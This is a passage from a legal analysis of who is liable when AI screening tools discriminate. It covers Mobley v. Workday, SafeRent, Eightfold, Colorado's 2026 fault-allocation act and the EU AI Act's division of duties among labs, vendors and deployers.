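The last argument is weaker than it looks, because people who join a lawsuit about being rejected have mostly been rejected, with or without AI. A better test would compare the gap between older and younger applicants at employers that had the features on with the gap at employers that had them off, but this also requires the applicant data. Evidence about who was scored may also be missing partly because of the dispute over data. Workday told the court in 2025 that it could look up an applicant's skills-match grade if the customer consented.

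Still, Workday has a serious point about variation among employers. If one employer read every application and another interviewed only people with "strong" grades, the tool had very different effects at each. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. The plaintiffs have not yet proved any of their claims.

### How firm is the agency theory?

*Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026), an essay in the *Stanford Law Review Online*, is the most developed defense of Lin's theory. It responds to the Supreme Court's June 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, which ended federal courts' 40-year practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. In January 2025, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the employment statutes, began to withdraw its support for suits like Mobley's. The agency theory would now be weaker if it had depended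 on the EEOC's opinion.

Chang argues that it never did. Title VII covers "any agent" of an employer but does not define "agent." In a 1992 case about the meaning of "employee," the Supreme Court held that when Congress leaves undefined a term with a settled common-law meaning, courts should assume it intended that meaning. *Loper Bright* requires courts to find a statute's best meaning for themselves, which returns them to the centuries-old common law of agency.

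Workday has used *Loper Bright* to challenge a different part of the case. It argues that Lin was wrong to let job applicants, as opposed to employees, bring disparate-impact claims under the age statute, because the earlier decision she followed had deferred to the EEOC. Lin answered that the earlier decision did not depend on deference. Workday repeated the argument in March 2026, when it asked to appeal before the case ends.

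The case may be most vulnerable on that question. Two federal appeals courts, sitting with all their judges, have held that the age statute gives applicants no disparate-impact claim. If the appeals court that covers California agrees, the federal claim that the 15,000 people joined will fail even if the agency theory succeeds, though the race and disability claims would survive.

One difficulty for the agency theory is that, at common law, an agent acts under the principal's control. An employer that buys a proprietary scoring tool can't see the scoring rules, let alone direct them, so the vendor looks more like an independent contractor. Chang replies that the law requires only a right of control, even one that the principal rarely uses, and that employers have it because they can switch features off, audit the results, overrule a score or cancel the contract.

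This reply seems too broad, because almost any business customer, including a spreadsheet company's, can cancel a contract or ignore a product's output. Lin and Chang both distinguish Workday from a spreadsheet company by how much of the decision the employer handed over, which Chang calls "decisional weight." The test is sensible, and the appeals court cases about delegated functions support it, but it is not obviously part of the common-law definition of an agent. Workday has also argued that the word "agent" only makes employers liable for their agents, and does not make the agents themselves liable. Lin rejected this argument, but the appeals court above her has not decided the question for outside companies.

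How much weight a tool carries in a decision is also hard to measure from outside. For a tool that only recommends, Chang asks whether recruiters really weigh its advice or nearly always follow it. The same software could therefore make its vendor an agent of a hurried employer but only a supplier to a careful one. Vendors would have good reason to require human review in their contracts, and perhaps less reason to find out whether it happens.

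### SafeRent and Eightfold

Plaintiffs have also sued tool vendors on other legal grounds. In *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions*, Mary Louis, a Black renter in Massachusetts with a government housing voucher, sued SafeRent and the building's management company after she was denied an apartment because of her SafeRent tenant score. She alleged that the score put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage because it relied on credit history and didn't account for the fact that a voucher pays much of the rent. SafeRent argued that landlords, not SafeRent, decide who gets a home, but in 2023 a federal judge allowed the Fair Housing Act claim against it to proceed.

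SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million without admitting wrongdoing, and the court approved the deal in November 2024. The company also agreed that for five years it would not give landlords scores for applicants with vouchers unless outside experts had validated the scoring. The settlement sets no precedent on whether screening companies are liable under housing law. But its terms illustrate the practical case for allowing suits against vendors, because the change to SafeRent's product affected many landlords whom Louis would never have sued.

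*Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in a California court on January 20, 2026, relies on consumer reporting law instead of discrimination law. Eightfold sells software that scores job candidates for employers. The plaintiffs argue that these scores are consumer reports, like credit reports or background checks, and that Eightfold compiled them without the safeguards required by the Fair Credit Reporting Act and a similar California law. Under the federal act, an employer must get an applicant's permission before obtaining a report and must provide a copy before rejecting the applicant because of it. The reporting company must let people see their files and dispute mistakes.

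Chang suggests that the lawyers, who include a former chair of the EEOC, chose a credit-reporting claim because Eightfold only recommends candidates and so has less influence over hiring decisions than Workday. A simpler explanation, which fits just as well, is that such a claim requires no proof of a disparity between groups, so the plaintiffs don't need the data that Mobley's lawyers have spent years trying to get. They also don't need to show that the vendor is anyone's agent, because the statute applies directly to companies that assemble and evaluate information about people for others to use.

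The drawback is that such a claim addresses secrecy, and bias only indirectly. A vendor could send every notice, correct every mistake and still sell a tool that marks down older applicants. But winning would give applicants access to their files, which might give some of them enough evidence for a discrimination claim.

### The federal retreat

On January 27, 2025, the EEOC took down 2023 guidance on how disparate-impact rules apply to hiring algorithms. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability and told agencies to make enforcing it a low priority. In December, the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers recipients of federal money. Chang treats all of these as changes in the executive branch's behavior that don't affect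 private employers' legal obligations.

In hiring, Title VII itself provides for disparate-impact claims, and a president can't repeal a statute by order. The claims are also fairly secure in housing, where the Supreme Court recognized them in 2015. They are least secure in lending, because the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact, and in November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved to drop disparate impact from its credit rules.

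The right to sue remains, but it can be harder to use without federal enforcement. The EEOC can investigate an employer and subpoena its records before anyone files a lawsuit, while a private plaintiff has to sue, survive a motion to dismiss and then fight for documents. Without the EEOC, plaintiffs lose the enforcer best placed to get around vendor secrecy, in a field where already few people sue. The federal government is also now less likely to support them in court. In 2024 the EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley's argument that Workday could be an agent. Chang thinks judges may still find that brief persuasive, though it no longer reflects the government's priorities.

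States have filled part of the gap. California's regulations, revised in October 2025, define an employer's agent to include anyone who performs a traditional employer function on the employer's behalf, even if an automated system does some or all of the work. Chang notes that this closely follows Lin's reasoning. Connecticut has focused on the deployer. Its SB 5, in force since October 1, 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defense to discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). Colorado has gone further by legislating how to divide fault between developer and deployer.

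### Has anyone reached the model maker?

In these three cases, Mobley sued Workday, Louis sued a scoring company and a property manager, and the Eightfold plaintiffs sued Eightfold. None of them sued the maker of a general-purpose model. All three vendors sell products designed to judge people, which makes it fairly easy to argue that they took part in the judgment.

Model makers are harder to hold liable under the agency theory. Chang would exclude a company that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download, because an employer that runs the model itself has delegated nothing to the publisher. Chang draws a similar lesson from *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case that OpenAI won in a Georgia court in 2025. A journalist had prompted ChatGPT, received false statements and recognized the errors within about 90 minutes. On Chang's reading, the journalist still made the decisions.

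The more common arrangement lies between these examples. A tool vendor sends résumés to a model that a lab runs on its own servers, and the model returns a ranking. Under Lin's functional test, the model does far more than a spreadsheet. But the employer has no contract with the lab, and the lab may not know the employer exists. A plaintiff would have to argue that the employer delegated screening to the vendor and the vendor delegated it to the lab. The lab could answer that its terms forbid automated hiring decisions without human review, so it never agreed to do the screening.

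Housing law does not require an agency relationship, but a plaintiff suing a lab would still have to trace the denial of a home back through the landlord's cutoff and the vendor's design to something in the model. Evidence would also be harder to get, since a lab is one step further from the applicant data than a tool vendor.

If a biased ranking came from the underlying model, the applicant today could realistically sue only the employer and perhaps the tool vendor. Either could be liable for a flaw it did not create and might not be able to detect, and its chance of recovering the money from the lab that built the model would depend largely on its contract.

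## How does Colorado divide fault between developers and deployers?

Colorado has courts divide fault between developers and deployers when an AI tool contributes to unlawful discrimination. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) sets this rule and prevents a developer or deployer from using a contract to shift its share of fault to the other. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on May 14, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It replaced a 2024 act that never took effect.

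### The 2024 act

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about someone's job, home, loan, schooling, health care or similar matters. It required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination. The developer's duty, unlike the deployer's, covered only the system's intended and contracted uses.

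The act also listed much of what a careful company should do. A developer had to tell deployers how it had evaluated the system and what it had done to reduce bias. If it discovered that the system had caused discrimination, it had 90 days to inform the attorney general and its known customers. A deployer had to run a risk-management program, assess the system's impact at least once a year, and let people appeal adverse decisions. Most deployers with fewer than 50 employees could skip the program and the assessments if they used the system as intended and did not train it on their own data.

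If the attorney general sued a company that had met all of its requirements, the court would presume that the company had used reasonable care, and the attorney general would have to prove otherwise. This would have spared courts some of the work of deciding how much care is enough. But a company might have met them all without making its tool any less biased.

The act was supposed to take effect on February 1, 2026, but in a special session in August 2025, lawmakers postponed it until June 2026, according to StateScoop. By then the financial industry had complained that the act's definitions were too broad and its impact assessments impractical, according to Bowen (2026), a lawyer at Krieg DeVault. A lawsuit halted enforcement in April 2026, and the legislature replaced the act a few weeks later.

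The text of the 2024 act does not support some lawyers' description of it as imposing joint and several liability on developers and deployers. It had no clause on dividing damages because it gave victims no claim for damages. Only the attorney general could enforce it, and it left people's claims under other laws as they were. A victim could have collected a whole award from one company only under some other law. Bowen's statement that the replacement eliminated a "cause of action" for algorithmic discrimination needs a similar qualification, since only the state could have brought such an action.

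### What each company must do now

The new act drops the duty of reasonable care, along with the risk-management programs, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) counts these among the original act's important safety and testing requirements. (EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, is an advocacy group.)

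The remaining provisions are mostly about information. The act applies to *covered ADMT*, meaning automated decision-making technology that materially influences a consequential decision. A tool's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. Having a person make the final choice doesn't exempt an employer. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) contrasts this with California's new privacy rules, which apply only when a tool substantially replaces human decision-making. Colorado's act also covers businesses of any size.

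A deployer must tell people that it uses such a tool. Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, it must explain the decision and the tool's role in it. The person can then ask how to correct wrong data. They can also request a review by a trained human with the power to change the decision, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable."

Under section 6-1-1702, a developer must give each deployer:

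- a general statement of the tool's intended uses and its known harmful or inappropriate uses;
- the categories of data used to train it, as far as the developer knows them;
- its known limitations and risks, including when not to use it;
- instructions for using and monitoring it and for human review;
- the information that the deployer needs for its own notices to the public.

The developer must also notify deployers of significant updates and keep records for at least three years. It can withhold trade secrets, but it must tell the deployer if it leaves out something the deployer needs for its notices.

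Colorado's new act does not require developers to test their tools for bias. It requires them to disclose only known limitations, while the 2024 act covered "known or reasonably foreseeable" ones. A developer that never checks how its tool treats older applicants has no known age bias to disclose. On its own, the documentation duty therefore discourages testing, though developers still have some reason to test because a court could treat the failure to check as fault in a discrimination case.

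Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. If the attorney general thinks a company can fix a violation, he or she must first give the company notice and 60 days to fix it. Companies that knowingly or repeatedly break the law have no right to this grace period, and the grace-period provision expires on January 1, 2030. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first fiscal year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one full-time employee. Half of that fiscal year falls before the act takes effect, but the sum still doesn't suggest that lawmakers expected many investigations.

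A rejected applicant therefore can't sue an employer for failing to send a notice. The applicant can still sue for discrimination under existing state law, and section 6-1-1707 governs how the court divides fault in that case.

### Section 6-1-1707, clause by clause

Subsection 1 provides that a developer or deployer "may be held liable" for discrimination when a covered tool materially influenced the decision. It is unclear whether this makes vendors liable or only assumes that some other law already does. Later subsections refer to "liability under this section," which supports the first reading. Under that reading, applicants in Colorado would avoid the dispute over agency that has taken up much of *Mobley v. Workday*. But the act also disclaims any new private right of action, so a court might still require applicants to show that Colorado's older discrimination statutes reach the vendor.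 Either way, the subsection covers only state claims and would not govern a federal claim in the same lawsuit.

Subsection 2 requires courts to allocate fault among developers and deployers according to their relative fault for the violation. The act neither defines fault nor lists factors for measuring it, yet disparate impact can occur without carelessness. Suppose a vendor tests its tool competently but misses a bias against older applicants, and an employer follows the vendor's instructions exactly. The resulting practice may be unlawful even though neither company did anything most people would call a fault, so a jury would have very little basis for assigning percentages.

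Under subsection 3, the section does not assign victims a share of liability unless existing law already does. So an employer probably couldn't reduce an applicant's award by arguing that the applicant should have asked for a human review. The subsection should also make it harder for jurors to shift blame to the victim, as some participants did in the mock-jury experiment.

The heading of section 6-1-1707 includes the words "no joint and several liability," but subsection 4 only prevents the section itself from creating such liability, "except to the extent permitted under existing law." A victim can still collect full damages from one defendant if another Colorado law allows it. Colorado has mostly applied several liability in ordinary injury cases since the 1980s, but the act doesn't settle whether discrimination cases follow the same rule.

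Subsection 5 is the main protection for developers. A developer is liable only to the extent that its tool materially influenced the decision and the deployer used it in a way that the developer "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for." Any one of these seems to be enough, so a vendor that advertises automatic rejection of weak candidates would probably meet the second condition even if its contract forbids that use. Parties will probably argue over who "configured" a tool. A vendor in Workday's position could claim that the customer did, and an employer could reply that the vendor built the setting and offered it.

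Subsection 6 preserves the deployer's liability for its own acts, including using a tool in a way the developer never intended, "if the developer … complied with section 6-1-1702." That condition is odd, because subsection 5 protects developers from liability for unintended uses whether or not they supplied the required documentation. If a developer supplies none and an employer then misuses the tool, the developer isn't liable under this section, and the employer can argue that subsection 6 doesn't apply to it. A court would probably still hold the employer liable under ordinary discrimination law.

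Subsection 7 voids contract terms that indemnify a developer or deployer for its own discriminatory acts or omissions. A vendor can no longer use its standard terms to make a small employer pay for the vendor's mistakes. A developer can still enforce an indemnity if it supplied the required documentation and the deployer used the tool in an unintended way. Developers and deployers can also negotiate the price and most other terms, and buy insurance.

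The ban may also block some useful agreements. An employer would reasonably want its vendor to promise to pay if the tool turns out to be biased, and that promise would give the vendor good reason to test. Bowen reads the ban as covering indemnity for a company's *own* violations, which would leave at least part of the vendor's promise valid. But the text refers to liability resulting from "the developer's or deployer's own acts or omissions," without specifying that the acts must be those of the indemnified party. Read literally, it could void a vendor's promise to pay for harm that the vendor caused.

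The last two subsections limit the defenses. Complying with the act doesn't excuse a violation of any other law, and neither does using automated technology. An employer that sent every notice on time can still lose a discrimination case, as can a vendor with perfect documentation.

### A $200,000 award

Suppose a rejected applicant proves discrimination under Colorado law and wins $200,000. The court finds the vendor 60% at fault, because its tool marked down older applicants and it had never checked for this. It finds the employer 40% at fault for rejecting everyone with a low score without reading their applications. (The award and the percentages are invented, and the example assumes that the law reaches the vendor.)

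| Situation | How a court reads the act | Applicant collects | Vendor pays | Employer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal use, both can pay | Each pays its share | $200,000 | $120,000 | $80,000 |
| Off-label use | All liability falls on the employer | $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 |
| Off-label use | The vendor's 60% goes unpaid | $80,000 | $0 | $80,000 |
| Normal use, vendor insolvent | Each owes only its share | $80,000 | $0 | $80,000 |
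| Normal use, vendor insolvent | The employer owes the full award | $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 |

If the employer uses the vendor's system normally, the vendor pays $120,000 and the employer pays $80,000. If their contract says that the employer will cover the vendor's liability, that term is void.

For off-label use, suppose the vendor sold the tool for filling warehouse jobs and its documentation warned against using it for management jobs, but the employer screened managers with it anyway. Subsection 5 reduces the vendor's liability to zero, but the act doesn't specify what happens to the vendor's 60%. The more sensible reading is that the employer owes the full $200,000, since it chose to ignore the warning and subsection 6 preserves its liability for that choice. The employer could answer that the bias was still in the vendor's tool, so the vendor keeps 60% of the fault despite having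 no liability. The employer would then owe only $80,000, and the applicant would lose $120,000 because two companies disagreed about how to use the software.

If the applicant sued the vendor too, the vendor might spend a lot on lawyers before a court agreed that the use was off-label. It could recover that cost from the employer if their contract had an indemnity, because the exception in subsection 7 would apply.

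Because the vendor is insolvent, it matters whether the percentages limit what the applicant can collect or only determine what the companies owe each other. Under several liability, the applicant gets $80,000 from the employer and has a worthless claim for the rest. But section 6-1-1706 provides that nothing in the act "limits or reduces any existing rights or remedies," including those under Colorado's anti-discrimination statute. The applicant could argue that an employer has always owed full damages for its own discriminatory decisions, whoever supplied the tool, and that limiting its liability to 40% would take away an existing remedy. The employer would reply that the legislature must have meant something by requiring courts to allocate fault.

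Both arguments seem reasonable, and the answer matters even when the vendor has plenty of money. If the applicant sues only the employer, the employer may claim that 60% of the fault belongs to the vendor, which isn't a defendant. The act doesn't change the ordinary rules on adding defendants, so a careful applicant will sue both.

### How a model maker can fall outside the act

Many tools are built on another company's model, and the act's definition of "developer" can include that company. Besides companies that sell covered tools, the definition covers anyone who develops a component that is "designed, marketed, intended, documented, advertised, configured, or contracted" for use in such a tool. A general-purpose model that isn't sold for any particular use may not qualify as such a component.

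A model maker that does meet it can still avoid duties if a vendor integrated its component into a covered tool without the model maker's "actual knowledge." This standard is generous to labs. The act uses a stricter one, what a developer "knows or reasonably should know," in defining significant updates, but the legislature did not apply it here. A lab that asks its customers what they are building may therefore acquire duties that a lab selling access to anyone with a credit card, without asking questions, may avoid.

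If Indeed's tool materially influences hiring decisions in Colorado, OpenAI, for example, could hardly claim not to know that its model was part of a hiring product, because it publicized this itself. Indeed's fine-tuning might still exclude OpenAI, since the act also excludes the earlier developer of a tool if an unaffiliated company changes its intended use by modifying it. That exclusion would not obviously help if the lab had expected the new use from the start.

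Conversational tools such as chatbots are also exempt if nobody markets, configures or intends them for consequential decisions and their use policy prohibits using their output in such decisions. The 2024 act had a similar exemption, but a chatbot lost it if it became a substantial factor in a consequential decision. The new exemption has no such condition.

Suppose an employer pastes 50 résumés into a general chatbot and asks for a ranking, which the chatbot's terms prohibit. If the exemption applies, the chatbot isn't ADMT, so the lab has no documentation duties and the employer has no duty to tell the applicants what it did. But the exemption may not apply, because it requires that the tool not be intended "by a person" for use in a consequential decision, and the employer is a person who intended that use. This reading would make the lab's exemption depend on whether its customers obey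 its terms, which the legislature probably didn't want.

Existing use policies may also be too narrow for the exemption. OpenAI bans automating high-stakes decisions only where there is no human review, but Colorado's exemption requires a ban on any use of the output in consequential decisions. A lab that wanted the exemption would have to prohibit employers from using its chatbot to screen applicants, even if a recruiter checked every result.

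A model maker outside the act has no documentation duties, and courts cannot assign it a percentage of fault under section 6-1-1707. If the bias in the example came from the underlying model, a court might count that flaw as part of the vendor's 60%. The vendor would then have to rely on its contract with the model maker to recover any of the $120,000. The ban on indemnities may not help the vendor, because it focuses on contracts between developers and deployers, and the model maker is neither. But the model maker also loses the protection of subsection 5, and any liability it has under other laws is unaffected.

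The act does not address catastrophic harm. Its duties and its rules on fault all depend on a consequential decision about an individual in one of seven areas, such as employment, lending or insurance. If someone used a model to help attack a power grid, there would be no such decision, so the attack would not change the model maker's duties under the act. The victims would have to rely on product liability and other existing law, which the act preserves.

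### The draft rules

Attorney General Phil Weiser has until January 1, 2027, to adopt rules on notices and consumer rights, and may also clarify what it means to "materially influence" a decision. A first draft in August 2026 offered a low and a high threshold for that term, according to the Taiwanese news report *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026). His department published an interim draft on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26.

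In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce welcomes the department's standard for material influence but objects to a presumption attached to it. Under the draft, a court or regulator would presume that a tool's output influenced a decision if the output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it was consistent with the outcome. The Chamber argues that this confuses correlation with causation, since a recruiter who independently reaches the same conclusion as the tool would trigger the presumption.

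The Chamber has a point, because an employer that rejects 95 of every 100 applicants will reject most of the people whom any tool scores low, even if its recruiters ignore the scores. But the employer can rebut the presumption, for example with evidence that someone independently reviewed substantial information about the applicant, and it is the party most likely to have that evidence. The Workday plaintiffs have struggled to get data, so there is a good case for requiring the company with the records to explain them.

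The draft would also require deployers to give people, on request, the final score or ranking a tool gave them. The Chamber wants deployers to disclose only the categories of personal data behind the score, arguing that scores could reveal how a proprietary model works and help people commit fraud. But the score may be the most useful item on the list for a rejected applicant. A large enough group of applicants who shared their ages and scores could begin to look for a pattern without first getting the data from a vendor.

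The Chamber also wants at least 12 months to comply after the final rules appear, or a grace period. The department has offered only a statement that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations." Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups also asked for more time.

EPIC instead objects that Colorado's approach is too lenient. In October, it called the proposed rules a positive step but argued, with two other advocacy groups, that they leave deployers ways to avoid responsibility. In May, EPIC had also criticized the act for not letting individuals sue companies that violate it. That criticism is fair for the required notices and reviews, whose enforcement depends entirely on a small budget. It doesn't apply to discrimination itself, because people keep their existing right to sue over it.

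### xAI's lawsuit

Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued Weiser in federal court on April 9, 2026, to block the 2024 act. xAI made six constitutional claims, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026). It mainly argued that developing an AI model is a form of expression, and that the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination would force it to change its training data and instructions to suit the state's views. Two weeks later, the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. This was the federal government's first attempt under a December 2025 executive order to have a state AI law struck down, according to the National Law Review (2026).

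Weiser then agreed with xAI to pause the case, and a magistrate judge approved the deal on April 27 (Chung, 2026, *Minute Order*). The court has not decided whether any part of either act is unconstitutional. The order also covers any replacement the legislature passed in the same session, so it applies to the new act. xAI has 28 days after the state adopts its final rules to ask for a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues. The attorney general can't investigate or penalize any violation that occurs before the court rules on that request or within 14 days afterward.

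Suppose the state adopts its rules on December 31, 2026, xAI files on January 28, and the court rules on April 28. The state could not enforce the law against any violation through May 12, even if xAI lost. The pause was still in place in early October, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026).

xAI may have trouble applying its original complaint to the new act. The duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination was its main target, and that duty is gone. EPIC thinks that the change may make some or all of the claims moot. The order allows xAI to amend its complaint, and it could try to argue that the documentation duties compel speech, but a duty to describe a product's known limitations seems a harder target than a duty to change the product.

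The order restrains only the attorney general, so a job applicant rejected on January 2, 2027, can still sue for discrimination under state law, and section 6-1-1707 will apply. The court may then have to decide whether the employer used the tool as the vendor intended, while the state cannot penalize the vendor for failing to explain the intended uses.

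## How does the EU AI Act divide duties along the value chain?

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives each company in the value chain its own duties before any harm occurs. A regulator checks whether each company did what its role requires and can fine it if it did not. The Act does not assign percentages of fault, whereas Colorado has courts divide fault after a discriminatory decision. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act and postponed many of its duties.

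### Who owes what for a CV-screening tool

A retailer might screen job applications with a tool that a vendor built on a lab's general-purpose model. Under the definitions reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the lab is the provider of the model, the vendor is the provider of the system, and the retailer is the deployer. The tool is *high-risk* because the Act's Annex III lists recruitment among the sensitive uses that trigger the strictest rules for systems.

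| Company | Role | Main duties | Apply from | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model and, if it poses systemic risk, test it and reduce that risk | August 2, 2025 | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Vendor | Provider of a high-risk system | Design, test and document the tool | December 2, 2027 | National authority |
| Retailer | Deployer | Follow the instructions, oversee the tool and inform applicants | December 2, 2027 | National authority |

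The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out the lab's basic duties. The lab must keep technical documentation for regulators, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. It must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own obligations. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this information as covering the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical specifications and training data, but doesn't mention bias tests. A known bias would presumably count as a limitation, but a vendor may have to find out for itself how the model treats older applicants.

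Labs that release a model under a genuinely open license and publish its weights don't have to supply either set of documentation, unless the model poses *systemic risk*. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or FLOP (basic arithmetic steps). The lab can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. The extra duties, set out in Holistic AI's *Article 55*, are to:

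- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, sale or use;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its hardware from cyberattack.

The vendor has the most duties. Article 16 requires it to make the tool comply with the Act's high-risk requirements. It must manage risks throughout the tool's life, check its data for bias, record the tool's operation in logs, write instructions, and design the tool so that people can oversee it. The tool must also meet standards for accuracy and security, and the vendor must run a quality management system and register the tool in an EU database. Before selling the tool, the vendor must complete a *conformity assessment* to show that the tool meets the requirements. A vendor of hiring software does this assessment itself. Among the uses in Annex III, only some biometric systems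 can require an outside assessor.

Unlike Colorado's new act, the AI Act requires someone to look for bias. The 2026 regulation made this easier by widening an exception to data protection law. The exception lets companies process sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity or disabilities, when they strictly need it to find and correct bias. But they may not let any other party receive or access the data, which seems to prevent the retailer from sending its applicants' ethnicity to the vendor for testing. The retailer can run its own tests, though the exception doesn't require it to.

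The retailer's duties are lighter. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires it to follow the vendor's instructions, assign trained people with the authority to oversee the tool, and monitor how it works. If the retailer controls the input data, it must ensure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using it and tell the vendor and the regulator. It must also tell applicants that it uses the tool. Many of these duties refer to the instructions, so the vendor partly decides what careful use requires.

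Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. This duty applies mainly to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A city government using the same CV tool would have to do this assessment, but the retailer would not.

### How a customer becomes the provider

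These roles can change after a sale. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer, distributor or other company takes on all the provider's duties if it does any one of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, although a contract may allocate the duties differently;
- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk;
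- changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

The branding rule is easy to apply. A recruitment agency that resells the vendor's tool under its own name becomes the provider, even if it has never seen the code.

A *substantial modification* is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its conformity assessment. It must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a retailer whose tool was assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer starts using it for internal promotions, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyzes videos of candidates. Schnurr thinks this would probably qualify. (The paper belongs to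 a project that had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, among others.)

Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might extend the tool to all its jobs, retrain it on the past year's applications, or lower the score needed for the shortlist, and any of these could change who gets rejected. The classification depends largely on which changes the vendor's conformity assessment anticipated, and Schnurr points out that this gives the vendor a strategic choice. Assessing the tool for many jobs and settings takes more work at the start, but makes customers more likely to remain deployers. If the assessment is narrow, a customer that changes a setting is more likely to become responsible for the whole system, including parts it can't inspect.

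The new provider therefore needs help from the original one. The original provider is no longer the provider of that specific system, but it must hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider access for testing. The 2026 regulation added this list and included breaches of the duty to cooperate in the offenses for which the Act sets a maximum fine.

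The original provider does not have to give this help, however, if it clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. This exception matters only when a customer changes a system's purpose, because in the other two cases the system was already high-risk. A lab that sells a general assistant could therefore add one sentence to its terms and have no duty under this rule to help a customer that turns the assistant into a hiring tool.

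Article 25 also covers companies that supply parts of a high-risk system. The supplier and the system's provider must have a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The 2026 regulation added "AI model" to the list of things supplied, so this rule now expressly covers the lab in the example. The rule has no exception for suppliers that rule out high-risk use. It exempts free and open-source components, except general-purpose models. Read literally, it requires a lab that lets anyone download its model to have a written agreement with every company that builds a high-risk system on it, which seems unworkable.

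The lab's duties may depend on whether the vendor bought access to a "system" or a "model." In Schnurr's view, a company that builds a recruiting tool on a licensed general-purpose system changes that system's purpose, so the lab's one-sentence exception could apply. If the vendor instead built a new system on the lab's model, the vendor would be the provider because it developed that system, and the rule on written agreements would apply. The two products could look the same to the retailer and run on the same servers.

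A written agreement may also be hard to get. A start-up can't force a large lab to negotiate, and the model contract terms that the AI Office may publish would be voluntary. The new fines also cover breaches of this rule. In principle, a regulator could fine a small vendor for lacking an agreement that its supplier refused to sign, though a sensible regulator would presumably look first at the supplier's refusal.

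### Changing the model itself

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a separate test for companies that modify a general-purpose model. A company becomes the provider of the modified *model* if its modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. If training took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold would be 10^25, and a fine-tuning run of 10^21 FLOP would fall short by a factor of 10,000. According to Freshfields, a company that can't find out or estimate the original figure should use a third of 10^25 FLOP as the threshold for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others.

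Even above the threshold, the company has to document only its changes and the new training data. The job site Indeed, which fine-tuned a version of GPT for its hiring features, would very probably remain outside these model duties, but it could still be the provider of a high-risk system. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

Computing power is a simple test but a poor measure of how much a modification matters. A short fine-tuning run could teach a model to prefer job applicants who resemble past employees, or remove the safeguards that stop it from helping someone make a weapon. The vendor of the hiring tool still has to assess and test the finished product, but the weapons case may involve no high-risk system, so the company that removed the safeguards could escape both sets of duties. The original lab would still have to consider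 misuse of its model, but it may have no control over copies already downloaded.

### Duties by use and duties by capability

The Act addresses routine and catastrophic harm with these two layers. The vendor's and retailer's duties depend on the system's purpose, so a recipe app built on the same model would trigger none of them. The lab's duties under Article 55 depend on the model's capabilities and apply however its customers use it. Colorado's act has only the purpose-based layer, while American laws on frontier models have mostly the capability-based one.

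The division isn't perfectly neat. Under the legal definition, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, a systemic risk can involve harm to fundamental rights that spreads "at scale across the value chain." If hundreds of hiring tools inherited the same bias from one model, that would seem to fit this part of the definition, and no single retailer could see the harm. But the definition also requires the risk to be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, so a lab could reply that the bias doesn't qualify because much weaker models are biased too.

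The code of practice that labs can follow to demonstrate compliance emphasizes catastrophic risks. It singles out four: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people. Discrimination in hiring is not one of the four, though labs that follow the code must also consider other risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

### The dispute of 2023

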